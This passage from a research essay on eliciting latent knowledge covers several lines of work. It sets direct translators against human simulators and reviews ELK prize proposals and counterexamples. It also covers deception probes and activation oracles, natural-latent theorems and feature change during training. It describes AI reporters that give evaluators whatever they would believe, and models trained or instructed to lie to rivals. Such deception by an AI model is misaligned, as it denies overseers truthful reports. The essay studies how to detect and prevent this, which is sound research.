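A penalty on complexity favors a direct translator over a human simulator only while the translator is simpler. The simulator has to contain the whole human model and a way of reasoning with it, whereas the translator needs only a formula for each human concept. But those formulas can get longer as the predictor's variables move further from human ones, while the simulator's size depends on people and stays fixed.

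To illustrate where the description lengths would cross, suppose, using invented figures, that a human simulator takes 1,000,000 bits to describe and the training questions involve 500 human concepts.

| The predictor's variables describe | Formula for each concept (bits) | Direct translator (bits) | Human simulator (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid objects | 200 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Molecules | 1,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
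| Atoms | 2,500 | 1,250,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Fields | 5,000 | 2,500,000 | 1,000,000 |

With these figures, the penalty selects the direct translator as long as formulas average less than 2,000 bits, and the human simulator beyond that. Training a separate reporter for a single concept, such as the diamond's location, would make this threshold much higher, because a translator for one concept takes only 5,000 bits even in the last row, while a simulator still needs nearly the whole human model. But there is no obvious limit to how long a formula can get, so the penalty could still select the simulator for some concepts.

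The developers could penalise computing time instead. A human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning for every question, while a direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. The counterexample is again a very large predictor. If it has ten trillion variables, the translator may have to read a great many of them to answer almost any question, while the simulator's computing time stays fixed as long as the training questions require only modest reasoning. Harder questions may not help. For example, if neither the predictor nor a person can decrypt a message, asking what it says gives neither reporter an advantage. Christiano and colleagues still found this approach more hopeful than penalising complexity, because they could not rule out a set of questions that would make simulation slower than translation.

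"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's calculation, since the predicted video comes last. This can fail if a robber tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the tampering has worked, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided. A reporter trained to answer as early as possible could then say "safe" based on what people will believe.

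How quickly translation gets harder depends on the kind of mismatch. People might think in terms of solid objects while the AI thinks in terms of atoms, or in terms of known particles while the AI thinks in terms of strings. Christiano and colleagues considered such deep physical mismatches useful as examples but unlikely. An AI might also predict society from high-level principles that never mention individual people, even though we care about those people's beliefs and preferences. They were by far the most worried about "messy" mismatches, where the AI's way of predicting has no clean relation to human concepts and may contain nothing a person would recognise as a concept. They thought this possible for large language models, whose internal workings people could only partly recognise. Even if a translation exists for such a model, it might have no short description.

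Language models also make it harder to compare the complexity of a translator with that of a human simulator. A model that learns from human writing may acquire human concepts, which would keep the translation formulas short. But the same training teaches it to predict what people will say, so it may already contain much of a human simulator.

### Proposals and objections

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to favour the direct translator. According to its *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge), it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. The winning proposals survived the counterexamples already published, but the organisers had a new counterexample for each main family of proposals.

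One family of proposals dealt directly with ontological shift. The developers would train a series of gradually stronger predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalise only the change from one reporter to the next. The first predictor might be simple enough for training to favour direct translation. After that, small updates to an honest reporter might always incur a smaller penalty than a switch to simulating people. The organisers compared this to a common optimistic view among machine-learning researchers that a system honest early in training will stay honest. In their counterexample, the predictor starts to use a second, fundamentally different way of predicting, at first with very little weight. Its predictions change smoothly, but the translator suddenly needs a new set of formulas. Adding a human simulator for the new part could incur a smaller penalty, leaving a reporter that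 translates some of the predictor's knowledge and simulates people for the rest.

Another winning idea was to penalise abrupt changes in answers. In its example, a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames and no viewer can see it happen. A direct translator treats the ninth and tenth attempts almost alike, whereas a human simulator abruptly changes its answer. The penalty fails if the predictor stores its knowledge in something like sentences, where inserting "not" is a tiny change to the stored state but a large change in the world it describes.

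These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but say little about how often it would. At the time of the report, Christiano estimated the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

Some critics doubted that anyone could automate the search for human concepts without building in human values. Suppose a method takes people's answers to easy questions and produces a reporter that never wrongly says yes and correctly says yes to at least one harder case. The developers can add that case to the easy ones and apply the method again. If the process never stalls, it ends with a reporter that answers every case correctly, including cases where people would first have to decide what their words should cover. For example, if surgery turned a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules, every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because it could not digest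 any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. The difference lies in what people want from dogs and diamonds, and the answers to the easy questions contain no information about that. The critics had no formal proof, but they concluded that such a method was probably impossible.

One reply was that the reporter could label such cases ambiguous, and the system could choose only plans that clearly keep the diamond safe. The critics answered that recognising where a concept stops applying already requires knowing what people care about. Others questioned the premise that the process never stalls, which requires it to find a suitable predictor at every stage. Once the cases include disputed ones, that premise is as doubtful as the conclusion. The replies seem strong enough for the SmartVault, because Christiano and colleagues limited themselves to questions with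 unambiguous answers, but they do not help an agent that has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

Even a shared ontology would leave part of the problem in place. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, assumed that the developers and the AI use exactly the same variables. They defined an honest answer as the value the AI's own model makes most probable, and an evaluation simulator as an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. They then proved two results about agents that perform optimally under every change in their circumstances:

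- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every such agent is an evaluation simulator. An engineer who always overlooks the same kind of bug, for example, will reward only agents that overlook it too.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided the method has no preference among agents that perform equally well.

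The second result depends on that lack of preference, but real training procedures favour some solutions over others. The theorem therefore shows that correct feedback cannot guarantee honesty, but not that dishonesty is likely. Friedl and colleagues also ask what an honest answer would be when the question is about something with no counterpart in the AI's model, which is the same difficulty as with the ghosts.

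### What probes recover from real networks

If developers cannot use feedback on answers to tell which reporter training has produced, they can look for the information inside the network. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from the network's internal activity. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every such pair in the wrong order.

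Probes can work well on data they weren't trained on. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced an earlier deception probe, trained on a language model that was instructed to be either honest or deceptive, and reports that it scored 0.963 on a separate set of role-played deceptions. With the threshold set to falsely flag 1% of ordinary responses, the probe caught 87% of the deceptive ones.

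Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a small game with the same ambiguity as the SmartVault. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then either an ally or a rival asks for it. Training rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals, until it lied in every rival game tested. In ally games, the true bit is always the answer the game calls for, so a probe trained only on those games could learn to track either. On rival games, where the two differ, such probes scored 0.006 as detectors of the truth, averaged over three training runs, and therefore 0.994 as detectors of the answer the game called for.

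Probes trained on both kinds of game, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activity, so the truth could still be recovered from it. However, these probes had about twice as many examples, and they needed correct labels for games in which the model lied, which the SmartVault's developers lack. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probes may only have read a stored copy of it. When the models had to infer the bit, none that Jayabahu tested lied reliably.

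Jayabahu's most telling result for the theory comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which was instructed but not trained to deceive rivals. Two probes, one fitted under the current system prompt and one under a different prompt, both classified every held-out ally game correctly. On the same rival games, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. So probes that do equally well on the easy cases can behave in opposite ways on the others in a real network, as Christiano and colleagues feared. Probes fitted only on ally games don't always fail, though. They scored 0.815 and 0.969 in two models that had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was.

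A gap between a model's answers and its internal activity can come from a simple bias towards one answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did. The model answered "yes" every time, yet probes tested on logical structures they had not seen in training scored 0.964 at separating valid from invalid conclusions. Without a probe, the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" just before it answered reached 0.887. The model was too biased towards "yes", and correcting for this with a single number raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model about thirteen times larger, the probe's advantage over comparing the two scores shrank to less than 0.01.

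Probes also found little when the model probably hadn't worked out the answer. Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the model whether the ant would end up at a given point. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe scored 0.58. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could predict the first digit of the correct sum even when the model answered wrongly, but only from the network's deeper layers. If the probe had been doing the addition itself, it should have succeeded at any layer where it could read the two numbers, so the model had probably computed something close to the right answer. The researchers did not claim that the network contained a clean representation of that answer.

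The SmartVault's harder problem is that people's labels may be wrong, and there is little evidence on this. Jayabahu's labels were ambiguous but correct, and the labels in the logic test were exact. Villuri and colleagues found that, for answers that models write freely, labelling correctness by rules of thumb could itself create a probe signal, which persisted when they tested the probes on different data. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a map is enough to label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false but does not show how the model classifies that sentence. When a probe disagrees with a label, the fault could therefore lie with the probe, the label or the model's own beliefs. In all these tests, people also chose the concept beforehand, whether a bit, a valid inference or a digit, so none of them required translating a concept that people lack.

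Activation oracles come closer to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues had in mind. They are language models that take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. One test in *Activation Oracles* (2025) was whether an oracle could name a secret word that another model had learned to hint at without ever stating.

An oracle can give a correct answer without having read what the model worked out. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activity and answer from the text alone. This would resemble a human simulator, which answers from the video and ignores the rest of the predictor's calculations. The researchers hoped to reduce the problem by using better training conversations and activity from several layers at once. A wrong answer is just as hard to interpret. *When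 Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an oracle may be unable to put into words a concept that is present in the activity, and that fine-tuning can leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts.

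## Which concepts are guaranteed to survive a change of model?

In all these probe and oracle experiments, people picked a concept and then tested whether a particular network contained it. It would be better to know beforehand. If every good model of the same data had to contain a counterpart of some concept, a programmer could use that concept in a goal and expect it to survive a change of model.

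According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many concepts are guaranteed to survive a change of model. The hypothesis is that a small amount of information about a physical system is usually enough to predict what matters about it from a distance, that people's ordinary concepts mostly capture this information, and that very different minds would arrive at roughly the same concepts. John Wentworth explained the hypothesis and its role in his research plan in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the AI alignment research podcast AXRP.

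Wentworth and Lorell see signs of this in everyday life and in current AI. Children can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of things it could mean. Neural networks contain many features that people recognise, and engineers have had some success in merging different networks. But none of this guarantees anything about the next person or network. In their September 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which translation is certain.

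### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, model the same data and agree on how to divide it into two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂. They assign the same probability to every combination of values but explain the data with different latent variables. In an ontological shift, Alice could be the agent before the change and Bob the same agent afterwards.

A latent variable *M* mediates between the parts if they are independent once its value is known:

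$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid m) = P(x_1 \mid m)\, P(x_2 \mid m)$$

If someone flips a bent coin many times, the early flips help predict the later ones only because they give information about the coin's bias. Anyone who already knows the bias learns nothing more about the later flips from the early ones, so the bias mediates between them.

A latent variable *R* is redundant if each of the parts *X*₁ and *X*₂ determines it alone, so that *R* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bicycle's colour, which any small patch of the bicycle in a photograph shows.

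A natural latent meets both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the movements of the molecules in one chunk give almost no information about those in a distant one.

A latent can easily meet one condition without the other. A complete record of *X*₁ mediates between the parts because it contains all the information *X*₁ carries about *X*₂, but it usually isn't redundant, because *X*₂ doesn't determine it. A constant is redundant but doesn't explain any correlation between the parts. For some data, no latent meets both conditions. Suppose two towns usually have the same weather, but every combination of wet and dry can occur. The weather in one town then never rules out either kind of weather in the other, so the only redundant variable is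 a constant, which can't explain why the towns' weather so often matches. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both parts, and the parts are independent once that value is known.

### Why a mediator must determine a redundant variable

The core theorem is that if *M* mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, and *R* can be computed from either, then *R* is a function of *M*.

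The proof is short when the data are discrete. Given any value *m* of the mediator *M*, the two parts *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. But both equal *R*. If *R* has some value with probability *p* given *m*, then both have that value with probability *p*² because they are independent, and with probability *p* because they are equal. So *p* = *p*², which means *p* is 0 or 1. *R* therefore has only one possible value for each value of *M*.

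Let *R* be a natural latent in Alice's model, and let *M* be whatever Bob uses to explain the connection between the parts. *R* must be a function of *M*, even if Bob thinks in terms of fields or of something nobody has named yet. If *M* is also natural, each is a function of the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept in different notation.

The theorem also has a converse. Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent. If Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's whatever he chooses, then each part alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition. So among latents that mediate, only natural ones have this guarantee. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell pointed out that the restriction to mediators is necessary, because a constant is a function of everything, so it would have the guarantee too.

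If Alice's utility function *U* depends only on *R*, and *R* = *g*(*M*), then *U*(*g*(*M*)) applies the same goal in Bob's model. The function *g* serves the same purpose as the map φ that de Blanc had to search for, but the theorem supplies *g* without requiring anyone to choose an error measure.

### When the conditions hold only roughly

Real concepts rarely meet either condition exactly. The approximate theorem measures the errors by entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Write *H*(*R*|*M*) for the uncertainty about *R* that remains after someone learns *M*. Then

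$$H(R \mid M) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid M) + H(R \mid X_1) + H(R \mid X_2)$$

The first term on the right is the information that the parts still give about each other once *M* is known. It is zero if *M* mediates perfectly. The other two terms are the doubts about *R* that remain after seeing only the first part or only the second, and they are zero if *R* is perfectly redundant. The inequality follows from two steps:

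$$H(R \mid M) \le I(R; X_1 \mid M) + H(R \mid X_1)$$

$$I(R; X_1 \mid M) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid M) + H(R \mid X_2)$$

The first step splits the uncertainty about *R* into the part that knowing *X*₁ would remove and the part that would remain. In the second step, any information *X*₁ gives about *R* is either shared with *X*₂ or part of the uncertainty that remains once *X*₂ is known.

Wentworth and Lorell state the bound as ε_med + 2ε_red. For two parts, ε_med is the first term above and ε_red is the larger of the other two, so their version differs only in counting the larger redundancy error twice. In their example, someone flips a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. The coin's bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Given the second batch, 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about the majority in the first, so their formula gives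 about 0.12 bits. The first batch fully determines its own majority, so the version with separate terms gives 0.058 bits, a tighter figure that they leave to readers as an exercise.

We can work out a smaller example by hand. A coin's probability of heads, *R*, is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, so before any flips there is 1 bit of uncertainty about *R*. Alice and Bob see two batches of 11 flips.

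If a batch has *k* heads, the odds in favour of 0.8 are 4 to the power 2*k* − 11, to 1. Six heads and five tails give odds of 4 to 1, while seven heads and four tails give 64 to 1. The table shows how much doubt remains after one batch.

| Split of the 11 flips, either way round | Probability of this split | Chance that the less likely bias is the true one | Doubt left (bits) | Contribution to the average (bits) |
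|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 0.048 | 1 in 5 | 0.722 | 0.0350 |
| 7 and 4 | 0.112 | 1 in 65 | 0.115 | 0.0129 |
| 8 and 3 | 0.222 | 1 in 1,025 | 0.011 | 0.0025 |
| 9 and 2, or more uneven | 0.617 | 1 in 16,385 or less | under 0.001 | 0.0003 |

The contributions add up to about 0.051 bits, most of it from the rare batches that split almost evenly. The bias mediates perfectly, and each batch nearly determines it, so it is an approximate natural latent. Any other variable that fully explains the connection between the batches leaves at most about 0.101 bits of uncertainty about the bias, a tenth of the original. For a variable with two values, the best guess has an error probability of at most half the remaining entropy in bits, so Bob could guess the bias from his own latent and be wrong at most about 5% of the time. If his latent is just the number of heads in the first batch, he is wrong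 1.2% of the time.

A batch of flips can easily determine the coin's bias because only two biases are possible. If the bias could be any number between 0 and 1, no batch would determine it exactly. In an earlier version, Wentworth and Lorell used looser "stochastic" latents, which each part does not have to determine exactly, but the guarantee was weaker. They later believed they had proved that a strict latent exists wherever a stochastic one does. They then found a fatal flaw in the proof, and the problem is still open.

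### Better predictions can break the guarantee

An agent usually changes its ontology because the new one predicts better, but the theorem assumes that both models make the same predictions. When de Blanc's agent discovers a fifth square in its corridor, it also changes its prediction of how many steps are needed to cross, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The agents have to agree only about the two parts in question and can disagree about everything else. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this is how scientific concepts can outlive the theories they came from. If an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, its natural latents over those parts will have counterparts in any new theory that explains how the parts are connected. A goal defined in terms of temperature should therefore survive a change of theory wherever the old theory's predictions were right.

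It is much less clear what happens when the predictions are only nearly the same. One reader of Wentworth and Lorell hoped that people's concepts would still have to map onto a superintelligence's in any domain where people predict almost as well. One of the pair replied that the theorems do not always hold in that case, a weakness the pair had already described in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*.

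In a hypothetical example of this, two computer files each contain 1,000 random bits. Alice is certain that they are copies of each other. Bob thinks there is one chance in 2⁵⁰ that they are copies, and that otherwise they are independent. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions, with the expectation taken under Alice's distribution, is 50 bits, which is small compared with the 1,000 bits in a file. For Alice, the whole content of the file is a natural latent. Bob sees almost no connection between the files, so a constant is an adequate latent for him, but Alice's latent can't be recovered from a constant.

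In the discussion of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, one commenter questioned whether two agents trained on somewhat different data would differ in this way. Another was not sure that natural latents ought to survive every small update. The second doubt is fair when it comes to prediction. If Bob compared the first 60 bits of the files and they all matched, he would be right to adopt Alice's concept. But this is a problem for anyone who wants a stable goal, because a modest amount of evidence can justify adopting or dropping the concept the goal depends on.

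Wentworth and Lorell also have a version of the theorem that does tolerate approximate agreement. It builds on the same theory of induction as AIXI and replaces entropy with the length of the shortest program that produces some data. No general procedure can compute that length, so it would be hard to check a real system with this version.

### Valuable things need not be natural latents

The guarantee also depends on how the agents divide the data. If the two parts were single flips of the coin instead of batches of 11, each would leave 0.72 bits of doubt about the bias. The bound would be 1.44 bits, which is more than the initial 1 bit of doubt, so the theorem would guarantee nothing. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into a few large parts for this reason. They usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, which seems reasonable for a gas, but it is harder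 to say what the parts should be for a concept such as fairness.

Even a simple property like redness can raise this difficulty. A marker's redness may be natural over the marker's parts, and a car's redness over the car's parts, but something else has to make them the same property. This problem led to a further theorem, in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*. If a latent is natural over a mixture of several data sources, and remains so when their proportions change, then it is approximately natural over each source. The post does not explain how this would apply to redness.

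Even if the parts and predictions meet the theorem's conditions, the theorem doesn't show that people value natural latents. One commenter on the 2025 paper liked the idea that an AI could gather information people lack, and people could then read the latent they care about from the AI's variables without seeing the evidence themselves. But the commenter added that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining. A coauthor of the paper agreed, and expected the problem of approximate agreement to arise here too. In the SmartVault, a perfect fake looks the same as the diamond in every frame of the video, so the presence of the real diamond is not redundant across the frames. The happiness of a distant stranger, one of the cases in the pointers problem, may leave even less of a trace.

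In other cases, more than one natural latent may match the old concept. Chemists can recognise carbon by its bonds in any sample, and physicists can tell carbon-12 from carbon-14 in any sample large enough to weigh precisely. Carbon and carbon-12 could each be natural over suitable data. The theorem would then guarantee that both concepts survive, but it would not determine which one the old word "carbon" meant.

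The theorem also places no limit on how complicated the function *g* can be. In SmartVault terms, it can guarantee that a direct translator exists for a natural latent, but a complexity penalty may still favour the human simulator. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have the hard task of working out which words refer to which latents. Even if a trained system contains the right latent, it may have learned to pursue something else that was correlated with it in training.

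### Does the world determine our concepts?

The theorem holds only under certain conditions. The natural abstraction hypothesis goes further, implying that important concepts generally meet them. In *An Ontology of Representations*, Margot Stakenborg accepts the mathematics but disputes this further claim. She sees the hypothesis as a new form of convergent realism, the view in philosophy of science that successive theories approach a single true account of the world, and thinks it has the same problems.

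One problem is that concepts rarely pass from an old theory to a new one intact. In Galileo's law, bodies falling near the Earth have a constant acceleration, but in Newton's theory their acceleration depends on their distance from the Earth's centre. Newton's theory therefore contradicts Galileo's law, although it implies that the law is approximately true. Newtonian mass is conserved, adds up when bodies are combined and is the same for every observer. Relativity has no exact equivalent, because relativistic mass differs between observers, and rest mass, though the same for all of them, plays a different role in the theory. The theorem is weakest in cases like these, where the two theories' predictions only nearly agree.

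She also argues from temperature, the standard example of a natural latent. In a simple gas, temperature corresponds to the average energy of the molecules' motion, but light, which has no molecules, also has a temperature. She concludes that temperature is a useful summary and not a division that exists in nature. This argument seems less damaging. The gas and the light in a furnace consist of different things, yet once they reach equilibrium, either one is enough to determine the temperature. That is what redundancy requires, whatever the parts are made of.

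She also argues that some physical quantities depend on choices physicists make. To calculate the entropy of a gas, for instance, they group its possible microscopic states into cells, and different cells give different entropies. She quotes Wentworth's reply to this sort of argument, which is that molecular collisions quickly erase all information about a gas's starting state except a few quantities such as its energy. Any observer who wants to predict the gas's later state can therefore use only those quantities. This is convincing for temperature and energy, and a thermometer gives the same reading whatever cells a physicist chooses. But the argument applies only once chaos has had time to erase the other information, and most of what people care about, such as friendships and forests, is far from equilibrium.

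Her last main argument, about the evidence from AI, is that current networks would be likely to acquire similar concepts even if the world did not favour any, because they learn from photographs that people took and text that people wrote. A network trained only on simulations of quantum mechanics might learn quite different ones. Defenders can reply that concepts should converge as the data become more varied. She answers that even all of humanity's datasets together would still come from human instruments pointed at what people found interesting. If she is right, developers can expect familiar concepts while they train on human data, but they have no guarantee beyond that. Her argument does not affect the theorem itself, since a system with stranger senses would still have to translate our natural latents over any data that it and we predict equally well.

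One reader of her essay reported experiments that supported neither side completely. When the reader's network could memorise its training texts, what it learned did not transfer to new ones. When there was too much text to memorise, a network of the same design learned concepts that carried over to novels it had never seen. The method also transferred between text and gene activity, which would be surprising if shared human data explained everything. Nobody has reviewed these results, and the experiments did not measure mediation or redundancy.

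No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to test whether the features of trained networks are natural latents. A reader asked whether Wentworth and Lorell had tried to turn the proof into an algorithm for matching concepts, but there is no mention of an attempt in the discussion. One of them wrote that anyone who applies the work directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused", and that they both want to complete a theory of agency first.

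An experimenter could nevertheless start with two networks that make nearly the same predictions about some data. They would divide the data into parts, then measure how well each part determines a feature of the first network and how much the parts still depend on each other once the second network's features are known. The theorem would then give a limit on the error in translating the first network's feature into those of the second. These quantities would be difficult to estimate for networks with thousands of units. An error above the limit would also not refute the theorem, because the two networks' predictions would never match exactly.

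## How do a network's concepts change during training?

To compare the concepts of two networks, researchers first need a list of the features in each. Most progress on such comparisons has come from studying single networks at different stages of training. Researchers look for features that an early saved copy of the network, called a checkpoint, shares with a later checkpoint. Most of their methods, unlike probes, need no labels.

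### Finding features and matching them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer of the network represents each token as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild those lists by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. If *x* is the activity at a layer, *d*ᵢ the direction of feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) how strongly that feature fires, then

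$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where *b* is a constant and nearly all the *f*ᵢ(*x*) are zero. To label a feature, a researcher reads the passages on which it fires most strongly.

The same network can yield different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, fitted dictionaries of 131,000 features to one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the dictionaries' random starting weights. Only 30% of the features were shared. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur contribute most to reconstructing the network's activity, while the others have little individual effect. Together, though, the unstable features covered regions of activity that did recur, which is possible because different sets of features can describe the same region.

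Anyone who fits one autoencoder to an early checkpoint and another to a late one will therefore find differences that have nothing to do with the network. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints. It takes in every checkpoint's activity on the same text, computes a single firing strength for each feature, and rebuilds the activity *x*ᶜ of each checkpoint *c* with that checkpoint's own directions:

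$$x^c \approx b^c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\,c}$$

If a feature is useless at a checkpoint, training shrinks its direction at that checkpoint to almost zero length. The direction's length at each checkpoint therefore indicates when the feature appeared and whether it lasted.

### From word endings to grammar

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study how three language models of about a billion parameters each learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. They picked checkpoints at which the models' accuracy or middle-layer activity had changed markedly.

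| Model | Tokens read by each checkpoint | Accuracy on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | Rises from about 50% to over 90% by 4 billion, then stays level |
| OLMo | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion | Mostly level after 33 billion |
| BLOOM (multilingual) | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | Jumps at 6 billion, level after 55 billion |

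The crosscoders had 16,384 features each and compared two or three checkpoints at a time. The test sentences came from BLiMP, MultiBLiMP and CLAMS, which are collections of sentence pairs where the two sentences differ in one grammatical point. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is".

To measure how much a feature matters, the researchers started from the model's preference for the wrong verb:

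$$m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{right})$$

A feature's indirect effect is the amount by which *m* rises when the feature is set to zero. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" 0.2, so that *m* is −1.10. If setting the plural-noun feature to zero makes the two words equally likely, *m* rises to 0 and the indirect effect is 1.10. Bayazit and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients instead of setting each feature to zero in turn. They then divided the size of a feature's effect at each checkpoint by the sum of its sizes at all the checkpoints compared. For example, effects of 1.10, 0.88 and 0.22 at three checkpoints would give shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

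In Pythia, many of the features that mattered early responded to particular words or word endings. Later ones covered whole grammatical classes.

| Pythia feature fires on | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| "man", including in "manned" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
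| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The preposition feature gained nearly all its importance after accuracy had levelled off. By then the model was using partly different concepts to get the same sentences right, and its test scores did not reflect the change. The "man" feature is an exception to the trend, although most features that mattered only at the first and last of these checkpoints were harder to interpret.

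BLOOM's features became less tied to single languages. A feature for the main verb of English sentences had importance shares of 0.78, 0.14 and 0.07 at the last three checkpoints. Another, for the idea of a boss, fired on "chief", "jefe" and "chefe", and its shares were steadier, at 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28. Among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap between each language's ten most important features dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens and was clearly higher at 341 billion. Hindi shared little with them except features for punctuation and brackets.

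Bayazit and colleagues describe the single-language features as merging into multilingual ones. The shares are consistent with merging, but they show only that some features lost importance while others gained or kept it. The network may still compute a feature with a low share without using it for agreement. The method also ignores the sign of an effect, so a feature that helped at one checkpoint and did equal harm at another would look stable. The researchers labelled the features by hand, which they acknowledge is partly subjective.

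The measure also depends on a model's output at each checkpoint, and early in training a model can represent more than it expresses. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia's internal activity on "The keys to the cabinet" after 1,000 training steps. The model's own output layer, which converts activity into scores for each token, scored "is" above "are". The finished model's output layer, applied to the same activity, scored "are" higher. Some features may therefore seem unimportant at early checkpoints because the output layer cannot use them yet.

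### The first one per cent of training

Pythia models were trained for 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each, so findings reported in steps, tokens or percentages of training can be compared. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models of different sizes. Most features began to form at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. Before then, the models mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. He and colleagues found that Pythia's output layer reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training (about 1.1 to 3.1 billion tokens). Both changes fall between the 1-billion-token and 4-billion-token checkpoints, where Bayazit and colleagues saw word-level features give way to grammatical ones.

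In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) used a different method and also found rapid change early in training. They trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints and treated two features as the same if their activations on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. The rate at which new features appeared fell about fortyfold over the first 1% of training, and another tenfold after that.

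Simple features tended to come first. In the larger model, Ge and colleagues found that features that respond to the preceding token arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that recognise a repeated sequence and help to continue it arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Another language model graded the complexity of 100 features from the smaller model, and the correlation between these grades and when each feature was strongest was only 0.31. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) report in *The Birth of Knowledge* that semantic features also have thresholds in model size, below which they do not emerge.

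Estimates of how long features last differ between studies. Ge and colleagues used a crosscoder and found that most features that formed during training were present at over 60% of the checkpoints, though 20 of the 32 checkpoints came from the first 7% of training. Stecher and colleagues used separately trained autoencoders on a smaller model. They found that 43% of the features with the most varied firing at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with only 0.6% of those with the least varied firing. The difference in methods probably explains part of the gap. Separately trained autoencoders can fail to find a feature again even when the network has not changed, so this method is likely to overestimate how many features disappear. A crosscoder has the opposite bias, because it saves space in its dictionary by using one feature for several checkpoints.

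Studies agree more closely that a feature's meaning can settle before its direction does. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, started each checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous one's weights. They found that most features formed gradually, and that their directions kept drifting after their meanings had stabilized. To test whether the later drift matters, Stecher and colleagues replaced the directions of 51 long-lived features in the finished model with their directions from step 1,000. The model's prediction error rose by 0.96 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits), slightly more than the 0.90 from removing the features. However, the features that contributed most had to do with the boundaries between bytes of text, and would hardly count as concepts in the ordinary sense.

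A monitoring tool can therefore fail even if the network still represents the concept it was built to detect. A probe fitted to an early checkpoint reads a fixed direction, and later training may have moved the concept to a different one.

### Grokking

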